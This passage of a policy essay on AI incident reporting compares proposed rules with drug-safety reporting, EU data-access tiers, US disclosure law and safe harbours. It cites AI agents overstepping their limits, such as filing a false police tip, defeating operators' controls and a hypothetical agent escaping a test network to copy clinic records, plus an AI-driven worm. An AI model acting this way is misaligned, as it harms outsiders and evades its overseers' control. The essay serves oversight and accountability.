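Counting faults instead of runs would give a much smaller number. Irregular later found that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to the same problem in one test scenario. One report from Irregular, naming the scenario and the wrong setting, would have been more useful than separate reports from several developers, who could each see only their own part. The duty to report should therefore extend to evaluators. A related precaution, suggested by SC Media's commentary, is to record the configuration of every evaluation, so that an evaluator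 that finds a fault months later can tell which customers it affected.

A workable rule could then split the events by what the agent reached:

| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches an outsider's system, or contacts an outsider, without permission | Short notice within 72 hours of discovery, and immediate notice to the victim |
| An agent defeats one of the operator's own controls but stays inside | Short notice within 15 days |
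| A control stops the agent, or testers find a dangerous fault that no agent has used | Quarterly list of faults, with the number of runs affected |

The periods in this table are only a starting point. The first row would have covered all the cases above, including the Irregular one, without anyone having to decide what "significant" or "uninstructed" means. The third row would give a regulator the patterns that GovAI wants with little burden on the developer. Developers could still game the third row, since a company that logs very little will find very few faults. It would help if regulators specified which data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends.

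Even a rule that covers every frontier developer misses incidents that don't involve one. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads itself from device to device. If somebody released such a worm, no AI company would have logs of what it did, and the first reports would have to come from victims and independent researchers. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, but members of the public can use this channel only if they know it exists.

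### A short first report, then a fuller one

Nuclear regulators separate the first call from the written report, and the EU code similarly separates the initial report from later ones. After the initial report, a company that has signed the code sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Root cause analysis can wait for the later reports. In California, developers may amend a report but don't have to.

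The first notice about the police tip could have stated in a few lines what the model sent and to whom, when this happened and when it was discovered, whether the test was still running, whether the police knew, and that the cause was unknown. An engineer could write this in an hour. The fuller report would cover why the model sent the tip, whether it had contacted anyone else, what the developer changed, and whether that change would have prevented the tip.

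This largely answers the Forum's objection that early deadlines produce unreliable reports. It doesn't reduce the number of reports and slightly increases the work for each, so the split by severity is also needed. Companies may also fear that a regulator or plaintiff will use a mistaken first notice against them, a problem for safe-harbour rules to address.

Reporting rules only partly address GovAI's concerns. A quick notice alerts the authorities to an incident while evidence still exists, but the developer writes the fuller report on its own failure. GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and follow-up checks that the developer has made the promised fixes. The Hugging Face incident led to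 outside investigations, but they were voluntary and limited in scope, and they left important questions unanswered.

An outside investigation of every incident would be far too slow and expensive. The regulator could decide after the first notice whether an incident needs one, and presume that it does when an agent has entered someone else's system or tampered with its own monitoring. The investigator would then work from preserved logs instead of the company's summary of them, and the regulator could send other developers the findings they can use.

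### The federal process

The US government does not generally require AI developers to report such incidents, but it is designing a requirement to do so or something close to it. On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to MeriTalk, the group has 120 days to send the President its recommendations, which would make them due on 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, instead counts from the adoption of the group's charter on 15 October, which gives 12 February.

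The Force first told companies, in a statement to Axios, that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News notes that the report did not specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. The visa forms prompted the statement, and Clayton later cited them to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

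At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of building the reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The officials discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

Michael's list is broader than the definition that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the next day. It includes jailbreaks, which aren't control incidents under that definition because an outsider causes them. In Hoefer's view, the Force looks at incidents of all kinds, while the three agencies look at cases where the model itself crosses a boundary. Michael could use a single form for both if it had a separate field for the cause. Without that field, the government's total will combine criminals' attacks on models with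 cases where a model attacked someone else's computers.

At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The officials also discussed limiting legal consequences for companies that report, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, describes a 12-month limit on liability to encourage AI companies to report. CNA and Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describe relief for organisations that suffer the attacks. Relief for victims would make it easier for a hospital to admit that an agent had got into its records, while relief for developers could also weaken the main threat behind the Force's October statement.

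A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports. The bill might not cover a false tip or a visa form, depending on how it defines a security incident. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It also plans to study what AI incident reports should contain. Its plan sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

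On 3 December, the Force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum wants near-miss reporting to stay voluntary, and this role gives it an early say in what its members monitor. The milestones announced at the meeting cover auditors, controls and board reviews. They leave it to Michael's standards to set what triggers an incident report and when it is due.

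## Side-effect reports and trial data in medicine

After an AI incident, investigators can often read the logs to see what the agent did. A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new medicine usually has no comparable record, and the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Pharmacovigilance therefore involves collecting reports of suspected side effects from thousands of doctors, patients and companies and looking for patterns in them. Much of the practice dates from the thalidomide disaster of around 1960, when a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before anyone connected the cases.

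### What makes a reaction reportable

The US rule for clinical trials, in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, applies to drugs that companies are still testing. The sponsor of a trial, usually the company developing the drug, must report a reaction that meets three conditions:

- Serious: it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It can also be an event that needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes, such as convulsions that doctors treat without admitting the patient.
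- Unexpected: the investigator brochure, the document that tells trial doctors about the drug's known risks, doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. If the brochure mentions raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.
- Suspected: there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, meaning that some evidence suggests a causal link.

The rule describes how much evidence is enough to require a report. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as liver injury. For a rare event without that association, such as a torn tendon, one or more cases may be enough. If the event is common among the people in the trial, such as a heart attack among elderly heart patients, a single case is almost no evidence that the drug caused it, so the sponsor must compare groups and report the event if it is more frequent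 among those who took the drug.

A single report can't prove that a drug caused harm. Proof usually takes many cases, and nobody would collect them if each doctor waited for certainty before reporting. The rule also states that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor may still deny it.

After deciding that the information qualifies for reporting, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to send the report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to every doctor running a trial of the drug. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 days of first receiving the information. A sponsor can therefore delay an ordinary report by deciding slowly, although the rule requires it to investigate promptly.

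The rule took its present form in 2010, after years of over-reporting by sponsors. The older version covered events "associated with the use of the drug", and the FDA blamed that vague wording for too many uninformative reports, according to Contract Pharma. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that uninterpretable single cases were distracting doctors and regulators from real problems.

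Trial doctors must still tell the sponsor about every serious event immediately, whether or not they blame the drug, as WCG's *FDA IND safety reporting guidance* explains. The sponsor, which can compare cases from all its hospitals, then decides which events to pass on. This is efficient, but it leaves the judgement with the party that has most to lose from a report. Two other duties partly offset this conflict of interest. The sponsor must report findings from animal tests and other studies that suggest a significant risk, as well as any clear increase in the frequency of a reaction already listed in the brochure.

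### A common form and a common dictionary

Reports from different companies and countries are useful together only if a computer can compare them. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the drug industry, publishes a standard electronic format called E2B. Its current version has 272 data fields, excluding technical headers. They include 96 on the patient, 76 on the drugs, 21 on the reaction, 13 on medical tests and 7 for a written account and comments. Most reports leave many fields empty. The EU requires this format for reports submitted to it (EMA, *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance*, 2026). The FDA has been moving trial reports to structured data because it found the older format inefficient and labour-intensive.

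Side-effect reports list each reaction as a code from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. If one doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction", MedDRA groups both under the same term. Broader terms above it let an analyst search for all heart disorders at once.

The same patient can also appear several times, for instance when both a hospital and a company report the case. The EU database links duplicates to one master case and keeps the originals, so analysts count the patient once but can still trace each version. AI incident records will need similar links, since a developer, an evaluator and a victim may all report the same break-in.

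### Twenty reports out of 200

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one drug, and 20 of them name liver injury. It holds 10,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 100 name liver injury. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

The share of reports that mention liver injury is therefore ten times as high for this drug as for all other drugs. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 6 to 16. If the drug had only 20 reports and 2 mentioned liver injury, the ratio would also be 10, but the interval would be about 3 to 38. Analysts commonly ignore ratios based on fewer than three cases.

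A ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely, because the database doesn't count the people who took the drug and stayed well. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 cases came from 2,000 users, a risk of 1 in 100, or from 20 million, a risk of 1 in a million. The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. If patients sent in another 1,800 reports of headaches, the same 20 liver injuries would make up 1% of 2,000 reports, and the ratio would fall to 1.

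Publicity can create a signal even when the drug isn't causing the injury. Suppose doctors would normally have sent 2 reports of liver injury and 180 others, for a ratio of about 1.1. A newspaper story that made them ten times as likely to report liver injury with this drug would turn the 2 into 20 and produce the figures above. A signal can also appear if doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people whose livers were already failing.

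So analysts use the calculation to decide where to look first. They then read the individual cases to see whether the injury began soon after the first dose, whether the patient recovered after stopping the medicine, and what other medicines the patient was taking. If they still suspect the medicine, someone has to study a group of patients whose number is known.

It is less clear how many people should be searching. EMA's *Signal management* describes an EU pilot that began in February 2018 and required companies with certain medicines to look for signals in the EU database. More than six years later, the industry said the pilot had added little to patient safety, according to Citeline's *End In Sight For Onerous EU Signal Detection Pilot*. The companies' view is weak evidence because they also wanted to stop doing the work, but the European Commission changed the rules in 2025 and the pilot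 ended.

### Who can see what in EudraVigilance

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the EU database, EudraVigilance. By 2015 it was receiving over one million reports a year, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Revised EudraVigilance access policy is adopted by EMA Management Board*. Companies must report serious suspected reactions to medicines on sale within 15 days of learning about them, and non-serious ones within 90 days.

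EMA sorts this information into tiers field by field. The table follows EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025).

| Recipient | Fields visible, out of 272 | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulators in the European Economic Area (EEA), the European Commission and EMA | 272 | Registered staff |
| Companies with a licensed medicine | 228, or 230 with the full written account; 272 for reports they sent | Registered staff; a formal request and a signed undertaking for the written account |
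| Trial sponsors | 272 for reports they sent; otherwise 53 | Registered staff |
| Academic researchers in the EEA | 228 | A research request and a signed undertaking |
| The World Health Organization's monitoring centre | 134 | A data-sharing arrangement |
| Regulators elsewhere | 134 | A specific request that meets EU data-protection rules |
| Health professionals and the public | 53 | None |

The public can look up a medicine on EMA's website and see totals, lists of cases and a short form for each case. The form gives the drug and the suspected reaction but only 4 of the 96 patient fields, and no test results or written account. The website covers only spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send on their own initiative, not those from studies. Doctors see no more than the public does, which seems too restrictive, since they could make good use of other doctors' notes.

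Nearly all the restrictions protect the privacy of patients and the people who report side effects. EMA also guards against harmless details that could identify someone when combined. Many organisations put a country code in the case number, so the public sees a meaningless number instead. The public form also replaces a national regulator's name with "EEA Regulator", because the name would reveal the country. In 2025 EMA removed two free-text fields from the researchers' version because they occasionally contained personal data, and left the other fields open.

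The level of access doesn't depend on who sent a report or which country it came from. EMA releases the same fields to a given group whether it publishes them on its own initiative or in response to a request, so an official can't favour one applicant and a journalist can't get more than a casual reader by persisting.

Researchers must meet more requirements to get their 228 fields. They describe their question, method and expected benefit to public health in up to 1,500 words and name a person responsible for protecting the data. Everyone on the team agrees in writing not to identify patients or share the data with anyone else, and to destroy it after a set period. EMA checks the purpose of the research but doesn't judge its quality. It asks for a copy of each article five working days before publication, for information only. A regulator that could veto awkward research would be much less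 useful to the public, so AI agencies that share test data with universities should accept the same limit on their power.

Published research suggests that outsiders use the data to study pharmacovigilance methods as well as to identify drug safety problems. *EudraVigilance Medicines Safety Database* reports that about half of the publications in one review described safety issues and 44% examined pharmacovigilance methods.

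### Pooling reports worldwide

A reaction that strikes one patient in a million may produce only one or two reports in a small country, too few for anyone there to notice. *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) set up its international monitoring programme after thalidomide. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs the programme's database, VigiBase, which holds tens of millions of reports. EU law requires EMA to send the Centre all suspected reactions that occur in the Union, which it does automatically through a direct computer connection.

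VigiBase trades detail for breadth. EMA sends it 134 fields, including 71 of the 76 drug fields but only 16 of the 96 patient fields, and no test results or written accounts. An analyst in Uppsala may spot a pattern across twenty countries and then have to ask the national regulators for enough detail to judge it.

Pooled figures are also a poor way to compare countries. In Ghana, reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). This is probably because more people learned to report, since medicines there surely didn't become ten times as dangerous in six years.

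### Publishing what companies would rather keep

Side-effect reports arrive only after patients start taking a drug, but evidence of harm may already exist in an unpublished trial. In 1980 British researchers gave lorcainide, a heart drug, to about half of some 100 men who had suffered heart attacks. Nine men on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers thought the difference was probably due to chance, and the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The trial stayed unpublished until 1993, when Cowley and colleagues reported it as an example of publication bias.

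Meanwhile, doctors prescribed similar drugs to large numbers of heart patients. In 1989 a large American trial found that patients taking either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The British trial was too small to settle the question and tested a different drug, lorcainide, but publishing its results might have prompted someone to run the large trial years earlier. The results could go unpublished without anyone lying, because nobody was responsible for them once the drug had been abandoned.

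Published trials leave out harms as well. *Why are there deadly drugs?* reports a survey of six leading medical journals in which 27% of trial articles gave no information about severe adverse events, and 47% didn't mention whether any patients had dropped out because of such an event.

Under Policy 0070, the EMA publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply for a licence. The policy covers successful, refused and withdrawn applications, so a company can no longer hide a trial in a failed application. It would not have made the lorcainide trial public if the company had never applied for a licence.

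The company proposes redactions and justifies each one in a table, and EMA decides. For a new medicine, the proposal is due no later than 30 days after EMA's expert committee gives its opinion, according to Garrido Lestache's *Overview process and timelines*. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* reports that EMA then has to publish within 120 days of the opinion. Patients' identities stay hidden. According to EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance*, the agency also allows a temporary redaction for interim results of a trial that is still blinded, meaning participants or doctors don't yet know who is getting the drug. Publishing these results early could spoil the trial, but they no longer need to be secret once it ends.

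The policy has been hard to sustain. EMA adopted it in October 2014, published the first reports two years later, and suspended the work in December 2018 while preparing for its Brexit move from London. The backlog grew to more than 1,800 procedures (Fernandez Lopez, *Publication of legacy clinical data*). EMA restarted with new active substances in September 2023. In April 2025 it added other applications, including those for new uses of existing medicines, but still excluded generics, as planned in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit* (Quigley, 2024). An AI agency that promised to publish safety reports would need staff to redact them, or publication would stall in the same way.

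Anyone can also ask EMA for a document under the EU's general law on access to documents. Drug companies went to court over two such releases. PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep the whole clinical study report for its drug Translarna confidential. According to Fieldfisher's *ECJ ruling wide free access to clinical study reports*, a competitor had asked for the report. MSD Animal Health and Intervet objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. In both cases, EMA had already blacked out some passages.

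The companies lost their final appeals on 22 January 2020, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). EMA may presume that a type of document is confidential, but it may always examine each document individually instead. A company that objects must identify the passages and explain how their release would concretely harm it. A general worry about misuse isn't enough. The company must also explain this before EMA decides, and PTC did so too late. Bore (2020) points out in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* that the court, in siding with EMA, disagreed with its own adviser, whose opinion had surprised many observers in September 2019.

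EMA had finished its decisions on the medicines before it released anything. The companies argued that early release would disrupt later decisions on generic copies, but the court treated those as separate procedures. The judgment is therefore less useful to someone who wants the file while a regulator is still deciding, which is when an outside expert could help most.

### How many reactions go unreported

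Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for side effects independently and then checked how many reached a reporting system. A median of 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the 43 estimates lay between 82% and 98%, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

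That range matters more than the headline figure. If 94% of cases are missing, the 20 reports of liver injury represent about 330 actual cases. They represent about 110 if 82% are missing and 1,000 if 98% are missing, and nobody can tell from the database which estimate is closest.

Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis makes the skin come away in sheets and is often fatal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* recounts that Canadian researchers counted 674 episodes in six years, only 4% of which had been reported to the national programme. Yet staff at one Australian centre had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions, so local habits seem to make a large difference. Underreporting also has simpler causes. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of health professionals there didn't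 know how to report a reaction.

If people under-report all reactions to a drug equally, the reporting ratio remains usable even when many reports are missing, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion. However, with so many reports missing, a fall in reports is not reliable evidence of a fall in harm. Similarly, if an AI developer receives no incident reports for a quarter, its agents may have been safe, or nobody may have been looking for incidents.

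### What AI could borrow

The AI incident thresholds would benefit from medicine's definition of "unexpected". A developer could list a model's known misbehaviour in its system card, with its severity and frequency, and immediately report only what is new, more severe or more frequent. This would cut the noise that worries the Frontier Model Forum. To stop developers from avoiding reports by listing every conceivable fault, the thresholds could also borrow the medical rule that a risk known for a class of drugs still counts as unexpected until the brochure mentions it for that particular drug. Similarly, a general warning that "AI agents may exceed their permissions" shouldn't exempt a developer from reporting a model that files false police tips.

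AI regulators could also adopt the principle that filing a report is not an admission of fault, the field-by-field access levels, and the requirement that companies justify each redaction. Under the redaction requirement, an independent reviewer should also check for hazardous passages, even when the developer has raised no objection. A drug company that forgets to object to a passage loses some commercial advantage, but if an AI developer overlooks a working jailbreak, strangers may use it.

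Reporting ratios will be of little use for AI incidents for now. EudraVigilance gets over a million reports a year about products that stay chemically the same for decades. The 80 or so known cases of unauthorised action by AI agents are spread across several developers and many model versions, so most combinations of model and misbehaviour would have one case or none. A new version may also replace the model before a pattern appears, and the same model behaves differently with different tools or instructions. An AI report form would therefore need fields for the model version, tools and instructions.

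But AI developers, unlike drug regulators, can count how often people use a model. Anthropic's three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, for example, are a rate of roughly 1 in 47,000. Spontaneous drug reports can't produce such a rate. Developers should therefore report the number of runs they searched along with the incidents they found. A regulator could learn more from that than from comparing report totals.

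The licensing requirement is the hardest part of EMA's system to copy for AI. Nobody may sell a medicine in the EU without submitting the trial reports to EMA, so companies can't respond to Policy 0070 by withholding them. US developers can release a model without a federal licence, and most of what the government sees comes through voluntary agreements. If an agency began publishing those files on EMA's terms, developers could send less. A publication rule would therefore also need to require developers to submit the data, including data on models they abandon as well as those they sell.

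## Protecting those who report and limiting secrecy

Outsiders who receive a company's safety data may be able to fine the company, sue it or compete with it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm, and that unclear law makes this worse. Lawmakers can reduce these fears by keeping reports confidential and limiting their legal use, but the same protections can hide negligence by a company or an agency.

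### What a company risks by sharing

The table covers US law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 helps with several of these risks, but only for cyber threats.

| Risk | Existing protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | Confidentiality contracts; officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime | A court can award damages but can't make the information secret again |
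| Freedom-of-information requests | An exemption for confidential business information | It may not cover results the government produces itself |
| Antitrust claims | The 2015 Act | Biological test results and release plans |
| Lawsuits by victims | Courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence | The report can still be evidence |
| Enforcement | Leniency policies in some fields | No general rule for AI reports |
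| Effects on investors | No general duty to announce bad news at once | The report can prove what executives knew when they reassured investors |

If a company gives an agency its lawyers' analysis of an incident, it usually loses the right to withhold that analysis from opponents in court. Sending the logs and a plain account of the facts instead is safer.

Publicly traded companies must also announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Attorney General can delay the announcement for reasons of national security or public safety. The rule was written for intrusions into a company's own systems, so it gives little guidance on a confidential finding that a model has a dangerous ability.

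### Freedom-of-information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. Before 2019, courts generally required proof that releasing information someone had been required to submit would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain.

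The Supreme Court removed the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court did not decide whether that promise is always necessary, so an AI developer should get one in writing before it sends the government anything.

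Since 2016, an agency can withhold information under Exemption 4 only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, and courts have disagreed about what this means for business information. CAISI's own test results didn't come from the company, so they may fall outside Exemption 4 except where they reveal something the company supplied. A separate exemption covers classified results.

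The ruling is worrying for the public because a company that never publishes its failed safety tests can cite that practice as evidence that the results are confidential. California goes further and exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from its public-records law, even if they contain no trade secrets. Residents therefore can't use that law to find out whether the state ignored a report.

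Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only the information they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings and exchange information with other authorities. But the EU's general law on access to documents applies to the Commission's files. The court rulings on trial data suggest that a developer would have to explain how releasing a particular passage would harm it, although a court could treat AI files differently.

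### What rivals may tell each other

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may exchange information if doing so doesn't reduce competition, but courts are especially suspicious of exchanges about current or future prices and plans. The Frontier Model Forum has built legal and technical arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, though its brief doesn't describe them.

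If one developer tells another that an odd phrasing gets past its classifier, there is little antitrust risk, because the second developer can use the warning to fix its own classifier. If the first adds that it will launch its next model in March at half the current price, the second could use that to decide how hard to compete. The legal risk is greatest if they agree to hold back their models until June. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if both companies wanted more time for testing.

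Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. A joint delay therefore needs either a law that permits it or a government order that applies to each company separately. Sharing plans with a government body is much safer, provided the body doesn't tell one company another's launch date.

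### Three kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour limits how a report may be used against the party that made it. Kolt and colleagues would protect developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends pilots to encourage candid early reports. The main designs are:

1. **Protection for the report only.** Nobody may use the report as evidence against the company, but regulators and victims may prove the same facts from other records.
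2. **Reduced penalties.** A company that reports promptly and repairs the fault pays a smaller fine. Victims can still sue.
3. **Full immunity.** A company that reports on time pays no fine, and nobody can sue it over the incident.

A company could report an incident promptly after ignoring an earlier warning. In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells her manager in March that a test environment can reach the internet, and he does nothing. In May, an AI agent escapes through that connection and copies records from a clinic. The company finds out the next day and immediately sends full logs to the clinic and the regulator.

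In this example, the law sets a fine of $1 million for the break-in and another $1 million for ignoring the warning. Under reduced penalties, prompt reporting cuts the fine for the break-in by 75% but does not reduce the fine for ignoring the warning. The table compares the fines, leaving out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

| Design | Fines if it reports | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of getting caught exceeds | The same, with an extra $3 million fine for concealment |
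|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for the report only | $2 million | Never cheaper | 40% |
| Reduced penalties | $1.25 million | 62.5% | 25% |
| Full immunity | None | Always cheaper | Always cheaper |

Reduced penalties for reporting work much better when the law also punishes concealment. With reduced penalties, the company pays $1.25 million if it reports and $2 million if it stays silent and is caught. Silence is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 62.5% (1.25 ÷ 2). Adding a $3 million fine for concealment raises the amount at risk to $5 million and lowers that threshold to 25%.

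Protecting only the report is fair to the clinic, which can still demand the engineer's March email. The law would have to state that the protection excludes documents that existed before the report, or the company could shield the email by attaching it. But the company gains little by reporting, and investigators can use its report to decide where to look.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced penalties since 1995 to companies that report their own violations. Under the policy as revised in 2000, it waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and the agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. An AI version could also exclude cases where a company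 ignored warnings.

Full immunity would get the report filed, but the clinic would get no compensation and the company would pay nothing for the manager's decision. Immunity would do the most damage where other controls are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which government testers could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. That framework relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to back up its other duties, and immunity would remove that liability.

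In US aviation, pilots and other workers send reports to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for someone who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviewed reporting in nine US industries and found that systems are rarely used for both learning and punishment, because the fear of fines discourages voluntary reports. It suggests separate systems for the two purposes.

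In March, the engineer in the AI example could have used a channel like NASA's. Her manager could hardly claim that his inaction was unintentional, so he wouldn't deserve the same protection. A second, compulsory channel would cover the break-in. There is some evidence that compulsory channels can reduce harm too. The same review cites a study in which identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

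For AI, the best combination is probably to bar promptly filed reports from being used as admissions, reduce the fine for the incident, keep the full penalty for ignoring a warning, and leave victims' claims unaffected. Near misses could go unpunished. The liability relief that the Super Intelligence Force discussed in November could take any of these forms, which would have different effects.

### Redactions in Anthropic's Risk Reports

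A safe harbour gives a company fewer reasons to withhold information, but the company will still want to remove some passages before publication. California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

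A good redaction removes as little as possible. A note such as "We removed the wording of one jailbreak, which still works; it succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts" lets readers know what kind of text is missing and see the result, whereas a blank page marked "commercially sensitive" hides both.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from 8 July 2026, provides for a public Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains its decisions to develop and release them. Anthropic aims to minimise redactions and lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for making them. It promises to disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, though it expects many justifications to be "very high-level".

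This is better than silent deletion, but the list of reasons is explicitly incomplete. The policy also does not forbid Anthropic to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, a limit that Anthropic's chief executive proposed two months later. The main internal check is that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can compare it with the public one.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions:

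- It covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons probably linked to automated research.
- Its redactions are so extensive that someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

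A heavily redacted report on a model that helps people make biological weapons but can't automate research would therefore not need outside review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of Anthropic's investors, has been able to ask for a review anyway. Dropping the first condition would be a simple improvement, because a report needs an outside reader when text is missing, whatever the model can do.

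The terms of the review are strong. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. At least one reviewer sees each section in full, except for material that Anthropic is legally barred from sharing or must withhold to keep its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers are to state whether they accept the reasons for the redactions and whether any redacted passage bears on their disagreements with the report. They can't reveal confidential details, such as a model's size, but they can warn the public that the redacted text matters.

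GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version, finds that Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. A reviewer can judge only what Anthropic includes in the original report, so they would not see a dangerous result that was missing from it.

### Counting what stays secret

Readers can't tell how many reports an agency withholds entirely, though they can count the redactions in those it publishes. The agency could therefore publish yearly totals. For example, it might state that it received 40 reports, published 25 in part and withheld 15, of which nine concerned security, four trade secrets and two open investigations. It could also state how many were overdue for review.

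There are so few frontier developers that even a published incident count can identify a company. The agency could combine categories or delay publication by a year, but it shouldn't use broad bands such as 0 to 499, as companies must when they report how many US national-security demands for customer data they receive. The total number of AI incidents might fit in the lowest band, in which case readers would learn little from it.

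Confidentiality should also expire automatically, as in the grading schemes above, unless the company successfully applies to renew it.

Agencies have their own reasons to hide reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their reputations. If CAISSI had approved a model that later broke into a hospital's network, both it and the developer might prefer to keep the test records secret.

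Congress can see what the public can't, because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. In practice, someone in Congress has to ask and the agency has to answer. A law could instead require the agency to give a named committee every withheld report twice a year, and require an inspector general to check a random sample. The President already has a similar duty to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. Members couldn't publish the details, but they could question officials, change the law or cut a budget. They would need staff who understood the reports.

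### Whistleblower channels

None of these checks helps if the company never files a report. Employees may then be the only people able to raise the alarm, as the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox were before Three Mile Island.

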